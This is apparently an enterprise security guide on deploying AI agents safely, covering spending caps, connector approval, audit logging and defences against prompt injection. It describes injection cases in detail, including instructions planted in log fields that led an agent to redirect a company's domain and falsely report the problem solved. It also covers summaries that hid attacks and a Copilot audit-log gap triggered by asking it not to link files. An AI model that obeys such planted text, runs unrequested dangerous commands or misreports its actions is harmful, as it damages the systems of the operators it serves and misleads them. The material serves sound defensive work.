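Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request that contains 20,000 input tokens and produces 1,000 output tokens costs $0.10 + $0.025 = $0.125. Prices vary a lot between models, so a team should use the figures in its own contract.

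The invoice agent makes about 1,000 requests a week, which would cost $125. A thief who sends two requests a second from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would make 446,400 requests, costing $55,800. A spending cap would reduce that cost considerably.

| Cap on the key | Most the weekend can cost | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $55,800 at this rate | None until the bill arrives |
| $2,000 a month | $2,000 | The agent may stop working until the next month |
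| $100 a day | $400 over four calendar days | The agent stops until the next day |

A daily cap of $100 is four times what the invoice agent normally spends on a working day, so it leaves room for busier days. At two requests a second, the thief would reach it in under seven minutes. Each application needs its own key and cap, or a thief who steals the key from one could use up the shared cap and stop them all. Administrators should also test that the cap blocks requests, because some cloud platforms have "budgets" that only send a warning email.

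An agent can run up a large bill without a thief if it gets stuck and keeps trying. Many agents send the entire history to the model again at each step. If each step adds t tokens, the total input after n steps is

t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

At 2,000 tokens per step, a 20-step run sends 420,000 input tokens and costs $2.10 at the price above. A 200-step run sends 40.2 million and costs $201, almost a hundred times as much for ten times the steps. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which lowers both costs. A limit of perhaps 30 steps per run would stop the stuck agent long before it reached the daily cap and leave enough money for the remaining invoices.

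### Approving a new connector

An approver can use the questions below to check a simple connector in under an hour. The questions apply to MCP servers, skills and suppliers' integrations, although a few will not fit every kind. The answers can go straight into the system's inventory entry.

| Question | Good answer | Reason to refuse or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it? | The maker of the service, with a link from its own website | Someone found it by searching, or an agent suggested it |
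| Who maintains it? | A named team that still releases security fixes | An archived or deprecated project |
| Which code runs? | A fixed version with a lock file, installed once | The newest version, downloaded at every start |
| Where does it run, and who can reach it? | A restricted account or a known supplier; sign-in required | An administrator's laptop, or a server open to anyone |
| What do the tool descriptions contain? | Only what each tool does; the approver has saved a copy | Instructions about other tools or unrelated files |
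| What does its token allow? | The folder or records it needs, read-only where possible | A whole mailbox or every site |
| Where are its keys? | In a secret store | In a prompt, a settings file or a shared repository |
| What limits its use? | A step limit and a tested spending cap | A warning email |
| When does the approval end? | A review date and a named owner | Nobody has decided |

People tend not to set an expiry date when they approve a connector. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, companies should retire connectors in announced stages, as software makers do with old versions, because otherwise agents keep calling tools that nobody remembers approving. An expiry date six months ahead is reasonable for most connectors. If the owner doesn't renew the approval, an administrator can disable the connector for a week to see who still needs it, then delete it and revoke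 its token.

An approval should cover only the version and permissions that the approver checked. If purchasing later wants a read-only connector to change supplier records, that is a new request. If the requester can't yet answer a question about the code or the token, purchasing can try the connector in a test account with invented data.

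## Logs of prompts, tool calls and user activity

Staff need logs to find out what an agent actually did, because a connector's approval form describes only what the agent is allowed to do. LLM application logs often contain the text of confidential documents, so a leaked log can do as much damage as a leaked file share. They also contain text written by outsiders, so an AI assistant that reads logs for the SOC can follow instructions an attacker has put in them.

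### The fields that explain an event

Suppose a supplier complains that the invoice agent sent the supplier's discount terms to a competitor. The analyst has to find the right run, see which emails and records the agent read, and determine what it sent and to whom. The table lists the log fields needed for this investigation and compares them with the common fields in Microsoft's audit record for Copilot.

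| Field | What the analyst learns from it | In Copilot's audit record |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who started the run, or that a schedule did | Yes |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and in which version | Yes |
| Model version | Whether the supplier had changed the model | Yes |
| Prompt | What the user asked for | Only its number |
| Retrieved documents | Where an instruction or false value may have come from | Yes, with sensitivity label and injection flag |
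| Tool call and arguments | Exactly what the model asked a tool to do | Plugin names, but no arguments |
| Result | Whether the action succeeded | Success or failure for each item opened |
| Approval | Who accepted the action | No |
| Outbound address | Where data may have gone | Only whether Copilot searched the web |

The arguments matter most in a tool call log, because for a mail tool they include the recipient and the message text. The orchestrator should record them just before it makes the call. Each record also needs the time and a run number that appears in the mail and finance logs too, so the analyst can match the entries.

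The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends logging the agent's internal reasoning, its use of memory and changes to its privileges. The reasoning can help investigators decide where to look, but it is weak evidence because the model generated it.

### What suppliers record by default

Microsoft automatically writes audit records for Copilot when a customer has auditing turned on. It handles other AI applications differently depending on how the customer uses them.

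| Record type | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CopilotInteraction | Microsoft's own copilots | Included |
| ConnectedAIAppInteraction | Custom or outside applications registered in the company's Microsoft environment | Included for those built with Copilot Studio or Azure AI Studio; some others cost extra |
| AIAppInteraction | Outside applications that the company has not deployed | Charged per record |

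Microsoft charges for records of activity in non-Microsoft applications and keeps them for 180 days. Its standard audit service has kept records for the same period by default since late 2023, and some licences allow longer. A company that hasn't turned on the paid records may therefore have a good record of how staff use its approved copilot but no record of their ChatGPT use.

The included records have gaps too. According to Microsoft's training material, they don't identify the device, so the analyst has to look it up in the sign-in log. They also don't cover Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off. For agents built with Copilot Studio, a separate Purview tool tries to retrieve the chat text. *Control 3.1*, a compliance guide published on GitHub, lists newer Microsoft records named AIInvokeAgent and AIExecuteTool, which may fill part of the gap in tool-call records.

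Companies that rent a model directly usually have to set up more of the logging themselves. Amazon Bedrock has traditionally recorded who called a model, but customers had to switch on logging of prompts and answers and pay for the storage. OpenAI has normally kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but this is of little use to the customer's own investigators. Suppliers change these terms often, so an administrator can check what is logged by sending a test prompt, looking for it in the log the next day, and noting the result and the date in the inventory.

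### Files that Copilot read without a record

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee collecting documents before joining a competitor could have used this to avoid detection. Korman found the fault while testing his own company's product, so other users had probably caused such gaps by accident.

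Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE number. The reason it first gave was that customers had nothing to install, and it later said that the flaw was not "critical". On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to tell customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1218.

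Microsoft's reasoning doesn't account for harm that could continue after the fix. The fix did not restore the missing entries, and customers who didn't know about the gap could go on treating their old logs as complete. In an investigation or lawsuit that relies on exported records from before 18 August 2025, a file's absence from those records does not prove that Copilot never opened it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after the fix, again asking Copilot for a summary without a link, and the file's name appeared in the audit record. Any administrator can run this test with a harmless document, and it is worth repeating every few months because Microsoft changes Copilot without customers' approval.

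Copilot's record seems to have depended on the links in its answer, which the user could influence. It is therefore safer for companies that build their own assistants to have the retrieval program log each file as it fetches it, before the model writes anything.

### How confidential text gets into logs

Suppose the HR assistant retrieves a restricted pay letter for a manager who is allowed to read it. The orchestrator places the letter in the context window. If the developers use a tracing tool to debug wrong answers, the tool may save the entire context window. If the request fails, an error tracker may save it again, and a developer may attach the trace to a support ticket. Anyone with access to one of these three systems could then read the letter, even if they can't open the HR folder.

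In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database, apparently built to run DeepSeek's service, held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Ordinary checks for open ports would have found the database.

A larger exposure came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, which offers access to many AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that Cybernews found an open storage area with 17.6 million files. More than 144,000 were AI chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that criminals found them.

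Monitoring services may also hold credentials. Developers use Braintrust to evaluate and trace their AI applications, and many had stored API keys for their model providers there. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, attackers got into one of Braintrust's AWS accounts and compromised those keys. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026 and the next day told customers to replace their keys. Rescana's *Braintrust AWS Data Breach Prompts Urgent API Key Rotation* (2026) reports one confirmed victim and three more customers with suspicious jumps in AI usage. Giving a monitoring service a separate key with a low spending cap limits what a thief can do with that key.

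The researcher HD Moore tested how often prompts leak from AI services. From July to November 2026, his team sent the services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password or a key to an empty Amazon account. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it showed which provider had leaked it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three providers had been breached without knowing it, and that resellers of model access logged customers' prompts. A company can copy the method on a small scale by putting one fake key in a test prompt and setting an alert for its use.

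Administrators should also check which applications can read the logs through an API. *Microsoft 365 Copilot interactions & Microsoft 365 Chat*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, describes a single permission, AiEnterpriseInteraction.Read.All, that lets an application read every Copilot conversation in the organisation. An archiving product may need this permission, but if any other application on the OAuth consent list has it, administrators should find out why immediately.

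### How much text to keep

Suppose 500 employees each make 20 requests a day, and the full record of each request, with its retrieved passages, takes up 30 KB.

500 × 20 × 30 KB = 300 MB a day

This adds up to about 110 GB a year, compared with about 7 GB for records without the text, at 2 KB each. Ingesting the full records into a SIEM that charged $5 per gigabyte would cost about $550 a year, so storage costs are a poor reason for an organisation of this size to discard the text.

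Agents that resend their whole history at each step can produce much larger logs. In the 20-step run costed earlier, only 40,000 of the 420,000 tokens are new. Logging only the new text at each step reduces the volume by about 90% without losing any content, as long as you also record when the orchestrator shortens or removes earlier text.

A better reason for caution is that some of the 3.65 million requests in a year's log would concern an employee's illness or a dispute with a manager. If staff think their manager reads their requests, some will move to personal accounts, where the company has no log. Employers may also need a legal basis or the agreement of staff representatives to keep such logs. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in technical systems that can monitor employees. Staff should know what the company logs, who can read it and for what purpose.

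| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full text | An analyst can see what the assistant disclosed | One leak exposes everything |
| Redact before storing | Removes many passwords, keys and card numbers | Misses confidential sentences; may remove part of an attack |
| Keep identifiers only | Shows users, files and tools with little private text | Doesn't show what the assistant wrote |

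Most companies should combine these approaches and keep identifiers longer than text. Keeping identifiers for at least a year would have covered the months that customers had to search after EchoLeak. Companies can keep the full text for 30 to 90 days in a separate store, where an analyst needs a case number and a second person's approval to open it. After an incident, they can keep the relevant conversations longer and let the rest expire.

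It makes sense to have a different rule for the invoice agent's tool calls and keep them as long as the invoices. The calls contain little about employees, and a payment dispute may begin many months later.

Redaction works best for secrets with a recognisable form. A redaction program can replace a key in the log with a fingerprint, calculated using the program's own secret, instead of deleting the key. An analyst can then see that the same key appeared in three conversations without being able to read it. The program has to run before the text reaches the tracing tool, or the tool will already have an unredacted copy.

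Even the identifiers in a log can matter in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side may ask for that file. A company should therefore agree on retention periods with its lawyers before its first dispute.

### When an attacker writes the log entry

A web server normally records the browser name that each visitor's software sends, and the visitor can change it to almost any text. The same applies to email subjects and the user names in failed sign-ins. If a SOC assistant reads these entries, they become part of its context window. The attacker doesn't need an account or a successful break-in, because the system also records blocked attempts.

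In September 2025 the security company LevelBlue showed that text in the browser name could make an AI summary of web server logs misleading. It later published a case involving failed Windows sign-ins, where the event log accepted at least 120 characters in the user name, despite a documented limit of 20, and another 120 in the domain field. LevelBlue put an instruction in these fields, and the model's summary wrongly named the payroll computer as the source of the attempt. An analyst who trusted the summary would have investigated the wrong computer. Microsoft decided that the long fields did not need an immediate fix.

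Such text can also affect commercial cloud assistants. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could plant instructions in a customer's logs that made Google's assistant show a convincing phishing link to anyone who asked about the entry. According to Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite*, one of Google's fixes was to stop displaying such links.

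The consequences are more serious if the assistant can change systems. In August 2026 the security firm Tenet demonstrated an attack it called Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a version in which the attacker sent a request containing malicious instructions to a website protected by Cloudflare. The firewall blocked the request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log, pointed the company's domain at a server the attacker controlled, and reported the problem as solved. This worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code.

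PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported attacks were laboratory tests. But an attacker could use many other sources in the same way, such as the error trackers, fraud alerts, support tickets and mailboxes where staff forward phishing mail listed in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026). Tenet also found more than 2,700 exposed keys that let anyone submit entries to a company's Datadog monitoring account.

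### How often log injection works

Three sets of tests from 2026 show how much the success rate depends on the model and the task. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) added hidden instructions to artificial logs of real attack types and gave them to GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) placed harmful repair commands in cloud logs and tested whether eight models would run them. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) hid instructions in a scheduled task on a compromised computer and measured how often four models, working as forensic investigators, reported finding no threat.

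| Test | Success without the protection | Protection | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang: label an attack as harmless | 68% | Mark log fields as untrusted data | 15% |
| Pandey and Bhujang: write a misleading summary | 96% | Also filter suspicious words | 27% |
| Shah: run the planted command | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model | Tell the model only to report | 0% to 30% |
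| Nakajima: hide the malicious task | 0% to 100%, depending on the model and request | Fixed steps and a strict answer format | 0% to 12% |

The first two rows show results for the most effective type of injection in each task. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got GPT-4o mini to label an attack as harmless, but fake notes from a security administrator often did. Testing an assistant only with that well-known order will therefore make it seem safer than it is.

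Summaries are a particular problem because an injection can succeed without producing an obviously false statement. In the test with the 96% success rate, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly labelled it as harmless. SOC staff are unlikely to notice, since they often use AI summaries because they don't have time to read the original entries.

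Models sometimes ran dangerous commands other than the planted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but in 19.4% of trials it ran dangerous commands it had devised after reading the log. Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. An agent that follows every repair note it reads can cause an outage without any attacker. Shah also found that cloud providers' injection filters missed almost all the planted text. Microsoft's Azure filter caught one example in 32 and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

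Studies disagree on whether strict answer formats help. Nakajima found that they did, but in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, fake administrator notes succeeded 33% of the time when the model could answer only with a few fixed labels, compared with 15% with field markings alone. The results probably differ because Nakajima's format also required reasons and suspicious file paths, so the model had to look at the evidence. A SOC that wants short verdicts from its assistant should at least require it to name the log fields that support each one.

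Most of these models are old, and newer ones will probably resist more of the same attack text. Ghostjacking is better evidence of the risk to current agents, though its success rate comes from ten attempts. None of the tests measures the risk in a particular SOC, because the SIEM may shorten or rewrite log fields before the assistant reads them. A team can check this safely by visiting its own website with a browser name that contains a request to add an unusual word at the end of any summary. If the word appears in the assistant's summary, the assistant could also follow an attacker's instructions placed in the same field.

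The best protection for most SOCs is to let the assistant read logs but not close alerts, change settings or run commands. Ordinary software should copy the source address, user name and time from the original record and display them beside the summary. In the case of the failed sign-ins, the analyst would then have seen that the summary listed the wrong computer. A serious alert should stay open until a person has checked the original record, regardless of the assistant's assessment.

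Some designs also keep most of the log away from the model. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, which shows the model a few sample lines and has it write a program to search the rest. The program runs without network access, so it can't send the log to an outsider. A malicious sample line could still influence the program, so for critical sources an analyst should read the program before running it.

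### Keeping agents away from their own logs

An agent with permission to delete logs can destroy the evidence of its own mistake. It can also delete logs at a malicious insider's request, as in the Five Eyes example of the patching agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve every request to delete log records.

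The orchestrator or another program outside the model should write each record and immediately send it to a separate system. The agent's account needs no rights on that system. The account also shouldn't be able to turn logging off, shorten the retention period or change which events are recorded, since any of these would have much the same effect as deleting records. The Ghostjacking agent falsely reported that it had solved the problem, but a separate record of changes to the domain would have shown the new address.

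A chain of fingerprints can reveal later changes to the log. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the logging program calculates each one from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone alters or removes record 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them, so the program should send the latest fingerprint to another system every hour. The chain can't detect events that the program never recorded, which was the problem with Copilot in 2025. To find missing events, staff need to compare the log with an independent source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

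Some agents also read their own logs to find out why a task failed. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that does this, logged text from outside web requests word for word, so an attacker could plant instructions in the logs for the agent to read. In Eye Security's test, the agent detected the planted text and raised an alert. The developers have since fixed the flaw. An agent that reads its own logs should get a copy with the outside text removed, and should not be able to change the original.

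An administrator can check the separation in a few minutes by signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to edit a test record, delete it and turn off logging. All three attempts should fail, and each should leave a log entry.

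## Judging the defences on offer

Many vendors promise to stop prompt injection before it does harm, often with a figure such as "blocks 99% of attacks". A buyer can't judge that figure without knowing which attacks the vendor tried, how many times, and on what kind of system. The buyer also needs to know how the product works, because some defences make the model harder to fool, while others limit what a fooled model can do.

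### Making the model harder to fool

Developers train their models to ignore instructions that arrive in emails, files and web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to resist injections from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while still finishing the legitimate task. Customers get this protection without installing anything, but they can't inspect it, and it may change with each new version of the model.

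An input filter is usually a smaller model that reads a document before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. It often has to decide without context. For example, a request to delete a temporary file is normal in an IT procedure but suspicious in a supplier's invoice. An output filter checks the main model's answer or proposed tool call for things like passwords and outside links. The EchoLeak attack got past both kinds of filter.

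Developers can also put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This takes almost no effort and made attacks on log assistants much less successful in tests, but the model can still follow instructions placed between the markers.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Running the model's code in a sandbox doesn't help when the attacker uses a route the sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email. Sandboxes also have flaws, as ChatMate and ReLeak showed.

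An outbound allow list works regardless of what the model has read, because ordinary software checks each address against the list. An attacker can get around it if a listed domain forwards requests elsewhere, as Bing did for SearchLeak. A list of three company servers is much easier to check than one that includes a large cloud provider, where attackers can also rent space.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further and keeps outside text from choosing the agent's actions. For the invoice agent, it would work roughly like this:

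1. One model sees only the operator's request, such as "read this invoice and draft the payment", and writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount and the supplier's number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against written rules. One rule might be that an account number may come only from the finance system.

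If the invoice contains a hidden request for a competitor's prices, the request can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw it. The second model could still return a false amount, so the finance system still needs to compare the amount with the purchase order. The design also fits some jobs badly, such as when an employee asks an agent to "do whatever this email asks", because the email has to determine the steps.

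Someone also has to write and maintain the rules for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* says that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and proposes a purpose-built language instead. A vendor that advertises a "CaMeL-style" product should be able to show customers the rules.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It is a variant of Willison's test that also counts the ability to change things. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Meta's example of an agent with all three is an assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*,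 such an agent should run under supervision, for instance with human approval.

The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "safe", which goes too far. An agent that reads public comments and posts replies on the company's website may have no access to private data, but a stranger could still use it to publish libel in the company's name. Applying the rule to one session at a time can also miss risks carried over in memory. If an agent reads a hostile page on Monday and saves a note to memory, Tuesday's session starts with untrustworthy input even if the agent opens no outside documents.

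### What happened when attackers adapted

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some attackers were programs with generous computing power that revised their attempts based on the results. Others were people, including more than 500 who took part in an online competition.

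Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero. The table covers ten of the defences and leaves out the two against jailbreaks. The tests differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

| Type of defence | Tested examples | Result of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
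| Marking or repeating text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success for both; known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
| Training on example attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for known attacks |
| Training on example attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Input filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
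| Input filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Success in every case tested |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

On some of these tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. A vendor that tests only with software may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

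The conditions favoured the attacker. When attacking a filter, the program received its confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing a company would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on effort, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also note that image-recognition models have become more robust when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI's method with GPT-Red seems closer to this than to MetaSecAlign's training on fixed examples.

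None of the 12 defences separated planning from outside text as CaMeL does, so these results don't apply to such designs.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63%. Anyone who knows the address of the purchasing mailbox can send 100 emails in an afternoon. If a better model lowers the success rate to 0.1%, the chance for 100 attempts falls to 9.5%, and the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to get back to about 63%. That is a real improvement, especially if a mail filter or an alert employee notices that many emails.

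Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but Anthropic measured a success rate of 78.6% over 200 attempts. The 17.8% is probably an average of some tasks where attacks succeeded easily and others where they failed every time.

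Using an average in the formula therefore tends to overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Success rates for 2026 models

Developers publish safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The table gives injection results from these cards, along with one earlier result for Google. A lower rate is better.

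| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, extended thinking | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, extended thinking | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |
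| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Simulated agent tasks, adaptive attacks | No fixed limit | Model Armor filter | Above 90% |

The setting can matter more than the model. Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret. Its instructions prohibited revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded, although the volume of mail got a Google account suspended and model usage cost $500. When the same model operated a computer, more than one attack in six succeeded, perhaps because an attacker's text can appear anywhere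 on a screen. A good result for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence about a product that clicks through web pages.

Digital Applied (2026) gives the figure of 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. It is unclear from the summary whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts did. If it is the share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, 200 of them would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios, the model is very hard to attack. Buyers should ask what a figure like this is a percentage of.

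OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions in the first months of 2026. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, averaged over the harmful actions in the test. Because the attacks came from outside OpenAI, this is better evidence than a test using a vendor's own list. But the attacks were months old when Astra came out, and probably nobody had adapted them to it. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a determined attacker would succeed more often.

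The results were better in OpenAI's internal test, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, counted per query, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. Astra's high score may be partly because the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training.

Models score even higher against direct attacks, and a sales presentation may quote only those scores, but an assistant that reads mail mostly faces indirect attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so about one in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in the previous model, which failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but did worse against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

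The choice of model within a family matters too. GPT-6 Sol failed on indirect attacks nearly fourteen times as often as GPT-6 Astra, assuming OpenAI tested both the same way. This is another reason to find out whether an automation platform can switch models without notice.

The Google figure in the table is from Nasr and colleagues' study and predates Gemini 4, so it shouldn't count for or against Google's current model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). A buyer should look up the results for the exact model version in the product.

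### What a 99% filter does to the alert queue

Suppose a filter detects 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A company runs it on 100,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1,009.8 |
| No alert | 0.1 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.2 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The filter raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real. At three minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 50 hours to check them all, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be a hundred times lower, at about 0.01%.

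A vendor may call this filter "99% accurate". On the same documents, a filter that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time. Accuracy is a useless measure when attacks are rare, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately. The false alarm rate should be measured on documents like the company's own, since IT procedures and security newsletters contain a lot of text that resembles an attack.

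If the 99% detection rate comes from tests on known attacks, the filter will catch crude attacks but may miss one written for this company. A stricter filter would catch more of these tailored attacks but also raise more false alarms.

How the application handles a flagged document matters as much as the rates. If the filter quarantines all 1,010, about 1,000 legitimate documents go missing, including some invoices. It is usually better for the application to process a flagged document without tools or web access. The employee still gets a summary, so a false alarm does little harm, and an attacker gains less from a real injection.

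### How much the better models change

The case for relying on better models has become stronger. In the Gray Swan test, OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between two models. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, thinks the developers' training has made these attacks much harder to carry out. This matters when choosing a model for an office assistant, because most companies will face many more copied attacks than original ones.

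OWASP advises designing an application as if the model will be fooled. The evidence comes from attackers who adapt. Within 200 attempts, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 57.1% of computer-use tests, even with safeguards. A coding agent withstood all 720 attempts in a test Anthropic commissioned, but a researcher's own attack succeeded against it within weeks. ReLeak got past Microsoft's protections three times in 2026. These results show that a defence can fail, but not how often a typical company will meet an attacker willing to make this much effort.

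Both sides can be right, because the average success rate of known attacks and the success of a determined attacker are different measurements. A better model will reduce the number of incidents, but even a very low success rate doesn't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. Permissions and outbound restrictions set that limit. Willison accepts that the models have improved but still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

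The developers give their customers similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. A good model may be enough protection for an assistant that only summarises public web pages. With the invoice agent, a person should still have to release payments, whatever the model's score.

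### Testing a claim before buying

A company can test a product in a trial account, with invented data and the vendor's written permission. The test suggested for log assistants also works here, using 50 ordinary documents and a harmless request to end the summary with an unusual word. If the product ignores the request every time, the administrator should reword it and try again, as a real attacker would.

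A clean result from 50 attempts can't confirm that a product is strong, because one that fails 6% of the time would pass such a test about one time in twenty. The test is still useful for finding weak products.

A more informative test leaves the model out. The administrator asks the vendor's engineer to submit a forbidden tool call by hand, such as a message to an outside address or a change to a supplier's bank details. This imitates a model that an attacker has already manipulated. If ordinary software refuses the call, it will refuse the same call whatever the model reads. If the call goes through, the product depends on the model's judgement for that action, and the customer should remove the tool or require approval.

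The vendor's answers to a few questions can show whether a trial is worth the time.

| Question to the vendor | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What share of attacks succeeded, in how many attempts, in which setting, and with which safeguards? | "We block 99%", with no further details |
| How did the product do against indirect attacks? | A figure for direct attacks, or for both together |
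| Who attacked it, and could they change their attacks after failing? | Only the vendor's staff, or only a public list of known attacks |
| Which model does it use, and will you tell us before that changes? | "Always the latest", with no notice and no new test |
| How many false alarms does the filter raise on documents like ours? | Only a detection rate or an "accuracy" figure |
| If the model obeys a hostile instruction, what stops the action? | "The system prompt forbids it", or only a second model that reads the same text |
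| Which addresses can the product contact, including from your own servers? | "Only trusted domains", without a list |
| On whose authority does each action run? | One account with access to every customer record |
| May we test it ourselves? | The contract forbids testing or sharing the results with our auditor |
| What was the last successful attack, and how did customers hear of it? | "There has never been one" |

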